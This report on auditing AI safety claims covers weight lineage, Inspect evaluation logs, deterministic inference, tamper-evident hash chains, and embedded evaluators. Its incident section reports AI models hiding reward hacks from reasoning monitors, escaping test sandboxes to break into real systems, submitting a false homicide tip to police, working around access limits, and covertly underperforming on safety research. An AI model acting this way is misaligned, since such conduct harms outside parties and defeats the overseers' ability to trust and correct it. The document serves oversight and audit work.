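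To check for a mark, the key holder needs the suspect model's weights but not the parent's. The marks do not show the order of the contributors or the rest of the family tree. Reordering the hidden units would probably scramble the marks too. Adding a mark changes the model's hash, so a laboratory would have to add it before running safety tests and recording the hash of the final weights.

### When the developer already knows the answer

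Inferring lineage does almost nothing to help a frontier laboratory manage its own models. The engineers already know which checkpoint they started from, and an accurate log is better than an inferred tree with 94% of its links right.

An auditor, however, may have no independent reason to believe the log. Suppose a laboratory says its new model is a light fine-tune of one the auditor has already tested, and that most of the old findings therefore still apply. If the auditor has both sets of weights, they can measure the distance between them and compare it with the distances for fine-tunes whose history is known. If the two models are as far apart as unrelated models, either the laboratory's account is wrong or somebody has rearranged the weights, and the laboratory should have to explain which.

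Outsiders can also look for a parent model that the developer has not declared. If a developer publishes the weights of a model it says it trained from scratch, anyone can compare them with the weights of earlier open models of the same architecture. Outsiders can do this for a closed model only if the developer gives them access to its weights.

For the history question, these methods can identify a likely parent, but they reveal little about the training data, the settings or the reasons for the training. They can also miss a generation. In the three-model example, if the laboratory withheld B, the method would make C a child of A, and the tree would look complete. An unusually low score on Shang and colleagues' test might hint at the gap, but their Llama experiment used sibling models in place of grandparents and grandchildren. And if a laboratory trains a new model from scratch on text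 its predecessor wrote, the new model may inherit some of the predecessor's behaviour but none of its weights.

Inferred lineage is weaker evidence for the identity question. A method that still works after someone removes most of a model's weights cannot distinguish an exact copy from a slightly altered one, and a slight alteration could remove a safeguard. If a company says that two hashes differ only because it serves the model at lower precision, a very small distance between the two versions would support that explanation but would not rule out a little extra training.

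## Inspect and shared evaluation records: repeating a safety test

Most safety claims rest on tests, because people cannot tell how a model will behave just from knowing its exact weights and where they came from. An auditor who doubts a test result needs the evaluation log, either to check the scores or to run the test again. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, is widely used to produce these logs. UK AISI also offers Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 ready-made tests that evaluators can run on any model.

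### What an Inspect log contains

Inspect writes a separate log for each test it runs. The reference page UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists well over a hundred fields, which fall into a few groups:

| Part of the log | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `eval` | The test's name, version and settings, the dataset and item numbers, the model's name, the package versions, and the version of the test code |
| `plan` | The steps the program follows to get an answer, such as letting the model use tools |
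| `samples` | For each test item, the input, the expected answer, the full conversation, the output, the scores and any errors |
| `results` | The overall scores and the number of items completed |
| `stats` | Start and end times, and the number of tokens used |
| `config_updates` and `log_updates` | Changes to the settings during the run and to labels afterwards, with the author and time of each |

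Along with the code version, Inspect records whether the folder contained uncommitted git changes. If it did, the recorded version isn't exactly the code that ran.

The log identifies the model only by a name, such as `openai/gpt-4`. It has no standard field for a hash of the weights, their numerical precision or the type of GPU, although evaluators can add these as extra metadata. If a company updates the model behind a name, two logs with the same model name may describe tests of different weights. Inspect does list "fallbacks", in which a different model replaced the one the evaluator requested.

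By default, Inspect saves the raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for failed calls, according to UK AISI's guide *Log Files*. An evaluator who expects an audit should turn on full logging, because the raw requests show exactly what the testing program sent. Full logging takes more space, but less than it used to. An agent's program typically resends the whole conversation with every call, so a log that stores each call in full grows with the square of the number of calls. Inspect now stores repeated messages once and compresses the log better, which made logs of typical agent tests about ten times smaller.

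An auditor can start a second run with two commands. According to UK AISI, `export-config` copies the settings from a log into a file, and `inspect eval` runs the test again from that file. The auditor should also install the recorded package versions and retrieve the recorded version of the test code, since a later version might have different questions or scoring.

### How close the second run should be

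*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), which draws on experience of running Inspect Evals, lists statistical rigour among the things AI testing needs beyond ordinary software practice. This matters when someone has to decide whether a second run agrees with the first. Because a model usually picks its tokens at random, two honest runs will rarely give identical scores. If a model refuses a share p of n prompts, and its answers to different prompts are independent, the standard deviation of the difference between two runs is at most

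√(2p(1 − p) / n)

If a model refuses 94% of 1,000 harmful prompts, the standard error of the difference between two such runs is about 1.1 percentage points, so chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 2 points. If the second run gives a refusal rate of 89%, something else has probably changed.

Rare answers are much harder to reproduce. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an auditor would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it again. A few failed attempts to reproduce it mean very little, and the original log may be the only evidence that the model gave it.

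### A common format for results

Inspect logs are detailed, but many published results come from other software or appear only as a number in a paper. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* says scores are hard to compare and replicate because reporting formats and runtime settings vary. The EvalEval Coalition, a community of researchers, launched a shared format called Every Eval Ever in February 2026, and IBM is part of a group working on it.

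The format is a schema in the database sense, and the coalition keeps a public collection of results that follow it. Anyone can contribute results from leaderboards, papers or their own runs. One record in the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* gives the score of a version of the model Grok 2 on GAIA, a test of AI assistants. The record lists Arcadia Impact as the organisation that ran the test, marks it as a third party, and gives the software used, Inspect version 0.3.87. Fields like these let users separate scores that companies reported for their own models from scores that outsiders measured.

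The score in that record is 0.03846, which could come from one correct answer out of 26 or six out of 156. Those are very different amounts of evidence. To check how the evaluator reached a score, an auditor needs the full log, including every answer, rather than just the summary.

*How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) announced in September that the two groups are now working together. Combining detailed logs with a common format could help explain why a score can't be reproduced. If two evaluators report 62% and 70% for the same model and test, a shared record could show that one of them allowed the model twice as many tokens, but not if neither recorded the limit.

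### Searching thousands of transcripts

Inspect can also turn a folder of logs into tables. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes four kinds of table, which have one row per test run, test item, message or event respectively. An auditor could use the events table to find every case in which a model ran a certain command, much as DQL finds every model with a certain layer. These searches are exact, so a second auditor who ran the same search on the same logs would get the same rows.

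Questions about meaning are harder to answer because no column shows whether the model tried to mislead its user. Evaluators therefore ask another language model to read the transcripts and label them. These readers are called scanners in Inspect Scout, which works directly on Inspect logs. Docent, a transcript-analysis tool from the research organisation Transluce, can import the same logs, according to Transluce's documentation page *Inspect*.

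People can no longer read everything a test records. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which AI agents did AI research and produced almost 13 million tokens, which would take one person about 16 working weeks to read at a normal speed. Its tool, built on Inspect Scout, puts the agents' actions, token use and model-written labels on one timeline, and links every label to the part of the transcript it came from. Unlike a final score, the timeline could show where the agents' effort went. It indicated that they spent most of it on routine operations and on writing their paper, and did little sustained work on forming hypotheses.

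Pilditch and colleagues warn that this kind of analysis gives evaluators a lot of freedom, which threatens reproducibility. Someone who tries five definitions of "deception" and three judge models can choose among 15 results. Transect keeps the definitions in a reusable file, but users supply the judge model and its settings separately, so an auditor needs all three. Because the judge can also be wrong, UK AISI's *Transect* (2026), the tool's announcement, advises reviewers to inspect both the supporting passages and how the automated analysis produced its judgements.

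### Why temperature zero is not enough

A model's output can vary even at temperature zero, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions, and that order is not always the same. Thinking Machines Lab found that when a language model generates text, the output varies because the server processes each request in a batch with others, and those other requests change. Given the same batch, a typical server gives the same answers every time. This differs from the common explanation that the many cores of a GPU finish in an unpredictable order and add up their results as they arrive.

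When a server has many requests to process, each core can take a different one and add up its numbers in sequence. When it has only a few, some cores would be idle, so the program splits a single sum between several cores and then combines their partial sums. Imagine a computer that keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4:

| How the work is divided | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
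| One core | 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and so do the next two additions | 100 |
| Two cores | 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101 | 101 |

Both cores calculated correctly, and each method always gives the same result. But a prompt sent at a busy time gets the first method's result, while one sent at a quiet time gets the second's. Different GPUs and software versions may also divide the work differently.

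Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different completions, each 1,000 tokens long. The most common one appeared only 78 times. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so the difference was harmless. In a long agent task, a different word near the start could lead to a different command and then to a different outcome.

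Deterministic software avoids the variation by dividing each sum the same way every time, even if this leaves some cores idle. In a test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The improved version took about 60% longer than the standard software, a bigger slowdown than LMSYS later reported for SGLang.

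An auditor could easily accept this slowdown for one test, but a company would probably not want to slow down its whole service. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues object that such software slows the server by a fixed amount, however few requests need repeatable answers. They propose "verified speculation" instead, which does not require rewriting the arithmetic. Switching off batching would also work, but the server would handle far fewer requests in the same time.

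If a laboratory uses deterministic software only for audits, the auditor tests a slightly different computation from the one that serves the public. The difference could matter when the test concerns an answer the model rarely gives.

### What to record for a repeat

Deterministic software is only one of the things a second auditor would need to match. The table compares the full list with what Inspect normally records when it tests a model on someone else's server:

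| What to fix or record | Why it matters | In a standard Inspect log? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model behind a name can change | Name only |
| Numerical precision | 8-bit and 16-bit weights give different outputs | Only if the evaluator adds it |
| Serving software, GPU type and batch handling | They affect the order of additions | Only if the evaluator adds them |
| System prompt | It can change almost any answer | Yes, except for text the provider adds out of sight |
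| Tools and test environment | Programs and websites change | Settings and responses, but not a copy of a live website |
| Sampling settings | They include the temperature, random seed and length limits | Yes |
| Grader | Another version may score the same answer differently | Name and settings, but not the weights |

The evaluator often cannot find out the details missing from the log, because only the provider knows its server's numerical precision, software and hidden instructions. An audit agreement would have to require the provider to disclose them.

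The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) notes that the grader in automated tests is often a language model. If the provider retires that model, nobody can repeat the scoring exactly. But if the log holds the original answers, an auditor can score them with a different grader, or by hand, without running the tested model again.

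### Detecting changes to a log

All of this assumes that the log hasn't changed since Inspect wrote it. When an evaluator corrects a score in Inspect, the log keeps the old value, the author of the change and the reason. This helps an honest team, but anyone who can write to the log folder can replace the whole file, including its correction history.

A hash chain makes such changes visible. Each record's hash covers its number, its contents and the hash of the record before it:

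h<sub>i</sub> = H(i, record<sub>i</sub>, h<sub>i−1</sub>)

where H is the hash function. Here is a chain of four records, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Record | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan: 1,000 prompts, with fewer than 10 harmful answers needed to pass | 0000 | a3f1 |
| 2 | Run started on the weights with hash 77c2 | a3f1 | 5e08 |
| 3 | Result: 17 harmful answers | 5e08 | c41e |
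| 4 | Reviewer has read the transcripts | c41e | 5d72 |

Suppose somebody later changes the 17 to a 7. The hash of record 3 is now, say, 90ab, which doesn't match the c41e stored in record 4. The forger can fix this by recalculating the hashes of records 3 and 4, but then the chain ends in a different value, such as e803. An auditor who received the original final hash, 5d72, on the day of the test will notice the difference. A full hash takes up only 32 bytes, and one outside copy is enough to detect a change to any record up to that point.

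Without an outside copy, the chain offers very little protection against tampering by the person who controls it. That person can rewrite the whole chain, or delete record 4 and leave a shorter chain that is still valid.

A digital signature lets anyone confirm that the company vouched for a particular version of the log. The company signs with a private key, and others check the signature with the matching public key. But the company can sign an altered version just as easily. It is better for an outsider to also sign and date the final hash, or for the company to publish the hash in an append-only log, a public list whose operator can prove that nobody has removed or changed old entries. Web browsers already rely on such lists to catch wrongly issued security certificates.

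### How far researchers have tested these designs

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small Python library, with a built-in hash chain, for recording decisions made with the help of AI. Its six types of record range from source documents to a person's approval. Each record links to the records it depends on, so a reviewer can trace a conclusion back to the evidence. Users can keep confidential documents out of the record by storing a document's hash instead of its text.

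The overhead is negligible. Adding a record took about 22 microseconds, and checking a chain of 100,000 records took 1.21 seconds. Nakrani then tampered with chains 2,000 times by editing, reordering, deleting or inserting records, and the software detected the tampering every time. This shows the code works, but any correct hash chain would do as well. Nakrani explains that the software detects a deletion because a later record no longer fits, which doesn't cover deletion of the last record in a chain.

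The trials did not test an attack in which an insider recalculates the whole hash chain, which Nakrani acknowledges would succeed. Sending the final hash to an outside service would prevent this, but Nakrani leaves that for future work. This is the most important attack to address when auditing a laboratory that stores its own logs.

Many related projects are at a similar stage. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, audit logs, provenance records and similar tools for machine learning in working organisations. They found many designs and prototypes but fewer tests in realistic conditions or over long periods. When two reviewers read the full papers to decide which to include, their initial agreement was only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so another team might have chosen somewhat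 different studies.

### Running the test on secure hardware

A hash chain can preserve the statement that a test used the weights with hash 77c2, but it cannot show that the statement was true. Secure hardware could do that. Some processors and GPUs can isolate a program in memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. In a process called remote attestation, the chip hashes the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in.

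For a safety test, the laboratory would supply encrypted weights and the auditor would supply encrypted questions. The isolated program would decrypt both, run the test and produce a signed statement containing the score and the hashes of the weights, questions and code. The auditor would never see the weights, and the laboratory could not train a model to answer the questions because it would never see them.

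The auditor would have to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip. Researchers have repeatedly broken such protections, sometimes by tampering with the machine, and a laboratory has physical access to its own machines. Large models are also harder to protect. At 2 bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model needs at least 25 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, and the protection has to cover the connections between them as well as the chips.

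### Records that were wrong from the start

Nakrani's design and ordinary Inspect logs both rely on people to record events honestly, so a log can be false even if it is perfectly preserved. For example, a laboratory could test a safer model under the name of the one it plans to release, and checking the hashes later would not reveal the substitution.

Omitting test results is easier than falsifying them. If a model has a 50% chance of passing a test and the laboratory runs it five times, there is a 97% chance that at least one run will pass. The laboratory could then hand over only the log of a passing run, and that log would be accurate. Inspect also lets evaluators mark individual items as invalid and run them again. They often have a good reason, such as a crashed server, but someone could use this feature to discard bad results.

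A laboratory could address this by registering each run with an outsider before it starts, as in the first two records of the chain above. If the auditor has 40 registrations and only 31 results, the laboratory has to explain the other nine. Registration only works if the laboratory cannot run unregistered tests first to see how they turn out. An auditor can also repeat a random sample of the registered runs, the only one of these checks that tests whether the recorded results were right.

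### Is the tested model the one people use?

Current tools are fairly good for repeating a safety test. An auditor with an Inspect log can immediately recompute the overall score from the stored answers, and can rerun most tests and get a score within a tolerance calculated in advance. An exact rerun is possible if the provider uses deterministic software and keeps the same weights and hardware available. For tests on live websites, the recorded transcript is probably the best evidence anyone will have.

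Confirming the model's identity is harder, because neither Inspect nor the common format connects a model's name to a particular file of weights. The laboratory could add a hash to the log, but without attestation the auditor would have to trust the laboratory's claim that the server had loaded that file.

Repeatable inference lets an auditor partly check whether a public service is running the archived weights. If the auditor can run those weights with the same deterministic software as the service, the two should give identical answers at temperature zero. A mismatch would show a difference in, for example, the weights, the precision or a hidden instruction. A match over thousands of prompts would be good evidence that the models are the same or nearly the same, but a small amount of extra fine-tuning might leave all those answers unchanged. The auditor should send the prompts from ordinary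 customer accounts, because a company that recognised an auditor's account could direct its requests to a different model.

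## Three laboratory incidents of 2026 and the records they depended on

In the second half of 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of something that went wrong while it was training or testing a model. These accounts give an incomplete view of how frontier laboratories use their records, because the companies chose what to disclose and their internal tools may be better than the accounts suggest. A laboratory that never searched its records would have nothing to disclose, so a lack of disclosures is not evidence of better record-keeping.

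### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. During reinforcement learning, a model may find a shortcut, called a reward hack, that earns a high score without completing the task. For example, it might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results. Developers can penalise such shortcuts, but if the penalty applies to the written reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

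Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change over the run |
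|---|---|
| Frequency of words related to hacking | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the total rose in line with the 26% figure, it would have taken 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half while it was getting worse.

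In a comparable run where the reward was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. Google treats this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. To make these comparisons, Google must have either stored the model's outputs from different points in training or kept checkpoints that could generate new ones.

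Anthropic made a similar mistake in its production training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a fraction of the company's runs had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning, and traces the error to several misconfigurations in the software behind its training environments. It does not give the number of affected runs or the duration of the error.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. In April, it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Automated monitors had already caught some flawed environments, but human reviewers had dismissed those warnings as false positives.

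### A query for rewards that read the reasoning

A provenance graph could expose this kind of error if it recorded which text each reward function scored. In terms of the W3C's PROV model, each scoring is an activity that uses a piece of text. A database could hold this information in two tables. The first, `graded_text`, gets a new row whenever a reward function receives text for use in training. The row gives the function's name and version, the training step, the response, and the positions of the first and last tokens the function received. The second table, `reasoning`, gives the positions of the reasoning in each response. This query finds every reward function that received any of it:

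```
select g.reward, g.version,
       min(g.step) as first_step,
       count(distinct g.response_id) as responses
from graded_text g
join reasoning r on r.response_id = g.response_id
where g.first_token <= r.last_token
  and g.last_token >= r.first_token
group by g.reward, g.version
```

The two conditions in the `where` clause are both true only if the two stretches of text overlap. In this invented example, the reasoning takes up tokens 201 to 1,700 of a response and the final answer takes up tokens 1,701 to 1,900:

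| Reward function | Tokens received | Does the query return it? |
|---|---|---|
| `tests_passed`, version 3 | 1,701–1,900 | No |
| `shortcut_penalty`, version 7 | 201–1,900 | Yes |

The result would show the first step at which version 7 read the reasoning and how many responses it affected. If the laboratory does not intend ever to train on reasoning, the query should return no rows, so the training program could run it after the first step and stop if it returns any. An auditor could also follow the lineage from the affected steps to every later checkpoint and released model. The records would be small. The first table would take up about 1.5 GB for ten million responses with three reward functions each, at 50 bytes per row.

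The training program has to write each row when it passes the text to the reward function. A table copied from the configuration files would show what the engineers intended, which could differ from what the reward function received if there was a misconfiguration. The recorded positions of the reasoning could also be wrong. If a model failed to mark where its reasoning ended, the program might treat the rest of the reasoning as part of the answer. An auditor could look for such mistakes by reading a random sample of the scored text.

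The query would also miss indirect effects. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so a penalty on answers alone could still change how the model reasons. Google's comparison run suggests that any such effect was small, but it was only one run.

Both companies may already have something like this query. Anthropic now requires rewards and environments to follow an agreed specification and has added technical measures against accidental training on reasoning. It does not describe the underlying records in enough detail to show whether an outsider could use them to check past runs.

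### A false tip to the police

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unwanted behaviour by its Claude models. The models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching webpages. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the cases it has identified so far had minimal real-world impact. It withheld the names of the organisations and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

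Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page mentioned an unsolved homicide and had a Philadelphia police form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the website contained no description of the perpetrator. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

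The tip was dated 18 July. The police system marked it as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The company had the evidence throughout those 72 days, so better storage would not have helped. A daily query could have:

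```
select run_id, time, url, submitted_text
from web_actions
where action = 'submit_form'
  and site not in (select site from test_sites)
```

Here `test_sites` lists websites built for testing, so the query returns every form that a model sent to a real website. It would have returned the tip by 19 July, but possibly among thousands of harmless submissions, since the test involved random webpages. Narrowing the search to ".gov" addresses would have missed the tip, because the police department's site is PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com. A reviewer would probably do better to have a language model read each submission and flag any that make factual claims to a real organisation, much as the scanners in Inspect Scout label transcripts.

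The query also depends on how the log records the model's actions. An agent that controls a web browser may submit a form by clicking a button, and a log of its commands might show only a click at certain coordinates. A record of network traffic would show that the browser sent data to the site.

### Searching past transcripts

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began to review its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this review, which searched the transcripts of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. By 24 July, the company had found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The prompts had told the models that they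 had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online.

That search missed some of the relevant transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company relied on AI agents to search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. In August, while gathering files for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, staff found another set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and it contained a fourth break-in.

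| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest of the first three break-ins | April | 24 July | About three months |
| Fourth break-in | January | August | Six to eight months |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

The missed set suggests that Anthropic had no reliable list of test runs that could reach the internet. A list based on the intended settings would not have helped, because neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about the misconfiguration. But a query could have compared those settings with the network logs and returned any supposedly offline run that connected to a public address. If the logs covered these machines, the query could have found the problem in January. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped find the problem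 sooner. Until then, it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only after the tests finished.

After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including transcripts from many non-cyber evaluations and reinforcement-learning environments. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known break-ins again and no other cases of similar or greater severity.

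This shows that Anthropic keeps a very large number of transcripts and can search them all within weeks. But finding all four known incidents is weak evidence that the search would find nearly all the others. If a search detects a share q of all incidents, the chance that it finds all four is q<sup>4</sup>, which is about 5% even when q = 0.47. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search, which weakens the evidence further.

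A random sample of the transcripts that the first stage rejected wouldn't rule out missed incidents either. If an auditor read 10,000 of them and found no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would mean over 140,000 incidents among the 472 million rejected transcripts. Planting artificial incidents in the collection before the search would be more informative. If the search found all 300 planted incidents, it would very probably detect at least 99% of similar cases, though it might still miss unfamiliar ones.

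Anthropic published the results of this search on 9 September, 19 days before it found the police tip. The tip's transcript might not have been among the 481 million, or the search might have excluded it as less serious than a break-in. A search for the worst incidents can work as intended and still miss something a police department would want to know about. An auditor therefore needs the search criteria and the list of transcripts covered as well as the number of incidents found.

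### What comparing checkpoints could settle

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that one of its models did worse on some safety research tasks than on comparable work. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find its exact cause. A test of saved checkpoints, like FlorDB's validation scan, could show roughly when the gap appeared but not which part of the training caused it, because many tasks, graders and settings affect the weights at the same time.

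Even the date when the gap began may be uncertain. If a laboratory tests each checkpoint on 400 tasks of each kind and the model completes about half of them, the standard error of the gap is about 3.5 percentage points. A gap that slowly grew to 6 points would have no clear starting date.

To find a cause, a laboratory usually has to train a model again with something changed. The language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind took a Gemini model that had received only pre-training and applied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The team concluded that these two stages together seemed to cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, and that later stages such as reinforcement learning did not. It had expected otherwise, and warns that the result may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

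Checkpoints also let a laboratory undo a change before it fully understands the cause. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" during reinforcement learning, even on tasks that never mentioned one. The model was also adding disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from an earlier checkpoint and changed the environments to keep the model from relearning these habits. It attributes the notes to environments that did mention a reviewer.

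Anthropic later tested a broader explanation for its models' behaviour, that flawed training environments make them more willing to cause harm in pursuit of a task. It trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less.

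The experiment shows that a high concentration of flawed environments in training can cause such behaviour, but it does not show that the smaller share in ordinary training caused the break-ins. Anthropic suspects that this smaller share contributed but says it was not the only cause. The company could test this more directly by returning to a checkpoint from before one of the affected models encountered the flawed environments and repeating the later training without them. It would need the full training state, the original environments and a record of when the model trained on each one.

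## What outside auditors can obtain and what the law makes laboratories keep

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves what to tell the public about the incidents of 2026. In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside evaluators would work in their offices and could check some of the companies' claims against internal records. These *embedded evaluators* see much more than earlier testers, but the companies still control part of what they can examine and publish.

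### The terms in 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the older arrangement. Testers received early checkpoints, and some also received versions with fewer safeguards or access to the model's raw reasoning. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. Under their contracts, anything they produced with an unreleased model was confidential, and "unreleased" applied to individual versions and checkpoints. A tester who found a problem in an early checkpoint might therefore have needed permission to describe it even after a later version came out.

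Where necessary, OpenAI also agreed not to retain data from the tests. This protects the tester's questions, but it can leave the tester with the only copy of the log.

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned one to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure to repeat this experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. OpenAI changed its method in response to their comments. However, a reviewer can more easily notice a weak method than an incorrectly recorded result.

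Outside auditors gained wider access in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of the company's risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides whether a piece of information belongs in one of them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited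 rights to publish.

Anthropic withholds information from the public because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show that information to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

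METR used the same access to examine part of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The disagreement suggests that the evaluators were willing to contradict Anthropic. Readers have little chance of working out who was right, though, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second team with the same access might reach a different conclusion without either team making a mistake.

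### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. The descriptions that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from OpenAI, together with Transluce's own announcement, give a fairly detailed list of what each will receive:

| Evaluator | What it will study | What it will receive |
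|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of training interventions, and behaviour that monitors flagged |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date | The ability to generate outputs from relevant checkpoints, plus transcripts from training and testing and the monitoring records |
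| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, and many transcripts from past training and test runs |
| Goodfire | A training run, through the model's internals | Access to analyse the internals with Goodfire's own software |

These are the kinds of record that earlier testers most lacked. With the checkpoints and training transcripts from one run, METR can look for when a behaviour appeared. Apollo will assess the claim that training did not reward models for subverting their safeguards, which nobody could check from the finished model alone. However, METR can only generate outputs from the checkpoints and does not hold the files, so it would need OpenAI to compute a checkpoint's hash while METR watches, or let METR compute it, to confirm which checkpoint it is testing.

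Goodfire's project is the only one of the four that centres on activations. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent assessment. Such work may still improve the model's safety, but it gives outsiders less to check.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. The team can request further access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will list its requests and OpenAI's refusals, and explain how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers will at least be able to tell whether Transluce searched and found nothing or did not search at all.

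OpenAI can request redactions from Transluce's report, and their agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A second auditor would need the committee or OpenAI to share them.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people working at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions weaken its case. Apollo can publish what employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

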